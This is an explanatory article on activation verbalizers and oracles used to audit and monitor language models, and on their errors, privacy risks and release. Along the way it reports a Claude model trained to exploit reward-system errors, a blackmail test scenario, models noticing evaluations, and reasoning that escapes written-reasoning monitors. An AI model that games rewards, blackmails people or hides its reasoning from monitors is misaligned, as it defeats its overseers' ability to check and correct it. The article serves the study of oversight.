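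Nobody can check directly whether the model "suspected" anything, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests and checked whether the rate fell. It fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the drops were small enough to be chance. They recommend using the rate only for comparisons; a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model was 20% sure it was in a test.

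It is less clear whether this helps someone who already has the model. In one experiment, AI agents had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its reward system. According to Anthropic, agents with a verbalizer but no training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. But when agents could search the early training data, which described those errors, searching worked well and the verbalizer added nothing. A tool like this seems most useful to a developer who has exhausted the other evidence.

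Anthropic now also runs monitors in production that build on tools for turning activations into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company wants them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Anthropic wants them partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have a stronger reason to read activations from ordinary users' conversations.

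### When a reading is wrong

Verbalizers often invent details, and inventing an intention could be harmful. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a user gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations at that point referred to deception.

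The references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. A separate analysis of the model's internal features showed that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that its own answer outweighed the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch at the last moment. An auditor who saw only the final activation might have wrongly reported that the model planned to deceive the user.

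A decoder's description can also be wrong about a user, for example by stating that someone is planning a crime when they are writing a novel about one. A developer can check the description against the conversation. Thieves and auditors who have only the vectors learn the most from a decoder, but they can't make this check. Many verbalizers readily produce false patient names, so someone who decodes stolen activations could get a convincing medical record for the wrong person.

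Reading more tokens makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each description has a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a crime, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 descriptions does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

so a monitor that reacts to a single mention would flag 39% of innocent conversations. If it required two mentions, the rate would be 9%. Real errors at nearby tokens aren't independent, but true claims do recur more often than false ones, which makes repetition a sensible requirement.

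Even a much better monitor would mostly flag innocent people if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a real threat, and the monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 80 real threats and about 10,000 harmless conversations. A flag could justify a closer look, but it would be a very poor reason to close someone's account. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a monitor's alarm may lead to human review or set off automated safeguards directly. It also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

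Activation oracles carry a further risk because they need a question, which can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a fabricated explanation about users choosing a memorable brand name. An investigator who asks "Is this user hiding something?" may get a fluent story that has little to do with the activation. A description produced without a question is better evidence, though it can still be false.

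Errors in the other direction can make a model look safer than it is. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation less often than the model's own writing did, mainly because the 50 randomly chosen tokens missed the short passage where the model mentioned one.

### Open release and its risks

Anthropic published its training code, along with trained verbalizers for several open models. Neuronpedia offers two of them on its website, for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also released the code and a public demo for an improved "lens", which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts in an activation.

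The main argument for open release is that outsiders can find the errors. Lin and Chanin ask readers to contribute benchmarks for verbalizers that are hard to game, and only people with access to a verbalizer can build them. If companies kept these tools private, the public would have to trust their accounts of what a model was "thinking". Keeping the trained verbalizers private would also do little to stop a capable attacker, who could train their own. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 data-centre GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

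The argument for restricting verbalizers is that a ready-made one saves an attacker the training and most of the expertise, and describes a person's traits in plain English. It may also work on models other than the one it was trained for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that their verbalizers seemed to transfer well between versions of a model with different fine-tuning, though they didn't study this carefully. If the public verbalizers also transfer, the one for Llama-3.3-70B could decode activations from a private medical chatbot that a company built on that model. Developers also can't recall a verbalizer once people have downloaded it.

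The case for release seems stronger for open models, because their weights are public and already allow more accurate attacks. A verbalizer is a modified copy of the model it reads, so publishing one for a closed model such as Claude would come close to publishing the model itself. Outside auditors of closed models therefore depend on the developer for access to the verbalizer.

### Limits on access, storage and output

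Neuronpedia limits each user to 120 requests per hour, with up to 16 tokens per request, to share the service fairly, and researchers can ask for more. The limit doesn't affect anyone who runs the public verbalizer on their own computers.

Compute is a stronger limit at present. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about 5 million tokens. This makes it impractical to read everyone's conversations in full, for protection or for surveillance. The limit will probably not last, because Anthropic is working to make its verbalizers more efficient and a linear lens needs far less compute.

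Where auditors work may matter more than which tool they use. Dong and colleagues describe an auditor who is allowed to examine activations but secretly keeps copies to invert later. A dishonest auditor could ignore a rule against keeping copies, but keeping the activations on the developer's systems would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. The plan is meant to make oversight more independent, but working on site would also give evaluators less reason to take data away.

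Developers have little reason to store activations for long. In Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's activations take up 8,192 bytes per token, roughly 2,000 times as much as the text, and anyone with the text and the model can compute them again. If a developer deletes a conversation to protect a user but keeps the activations, the conversation may still be recoverable from them. Investigations of serious incidents might justify an exception, because recomputing the activations doesn't always give identical results. In the odd-number experiment on Opus 4.6, tiny numerical differences between runs could change the answer.

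A monitor can also save only a yes-or-no answer to one question, which reveals at most one bit about the conversation, instead of a 500-token description. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the company Goodfire, describes probes of roughly this kind that detect when a model is cheating on its task. Goodfire presents them as a fast way to monitor models at scale, but a cheating score also reveals much less about the user than a description does. How much privacy this protects depends on the question, since a probe for pregnancy or political views would be just as narrow but far more invasive.

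Narrow monitors detect only what someone thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that any question prepared in advance would have led them to the Russian-speaking user and the faulty training data behind that error. Developers could reserve open-ended descriptions for test conversations with invented users and use narrow probes on real conversations. They would use a verbalizer on a real conversation only after a probe or a user's complaint gave them a specific reason.
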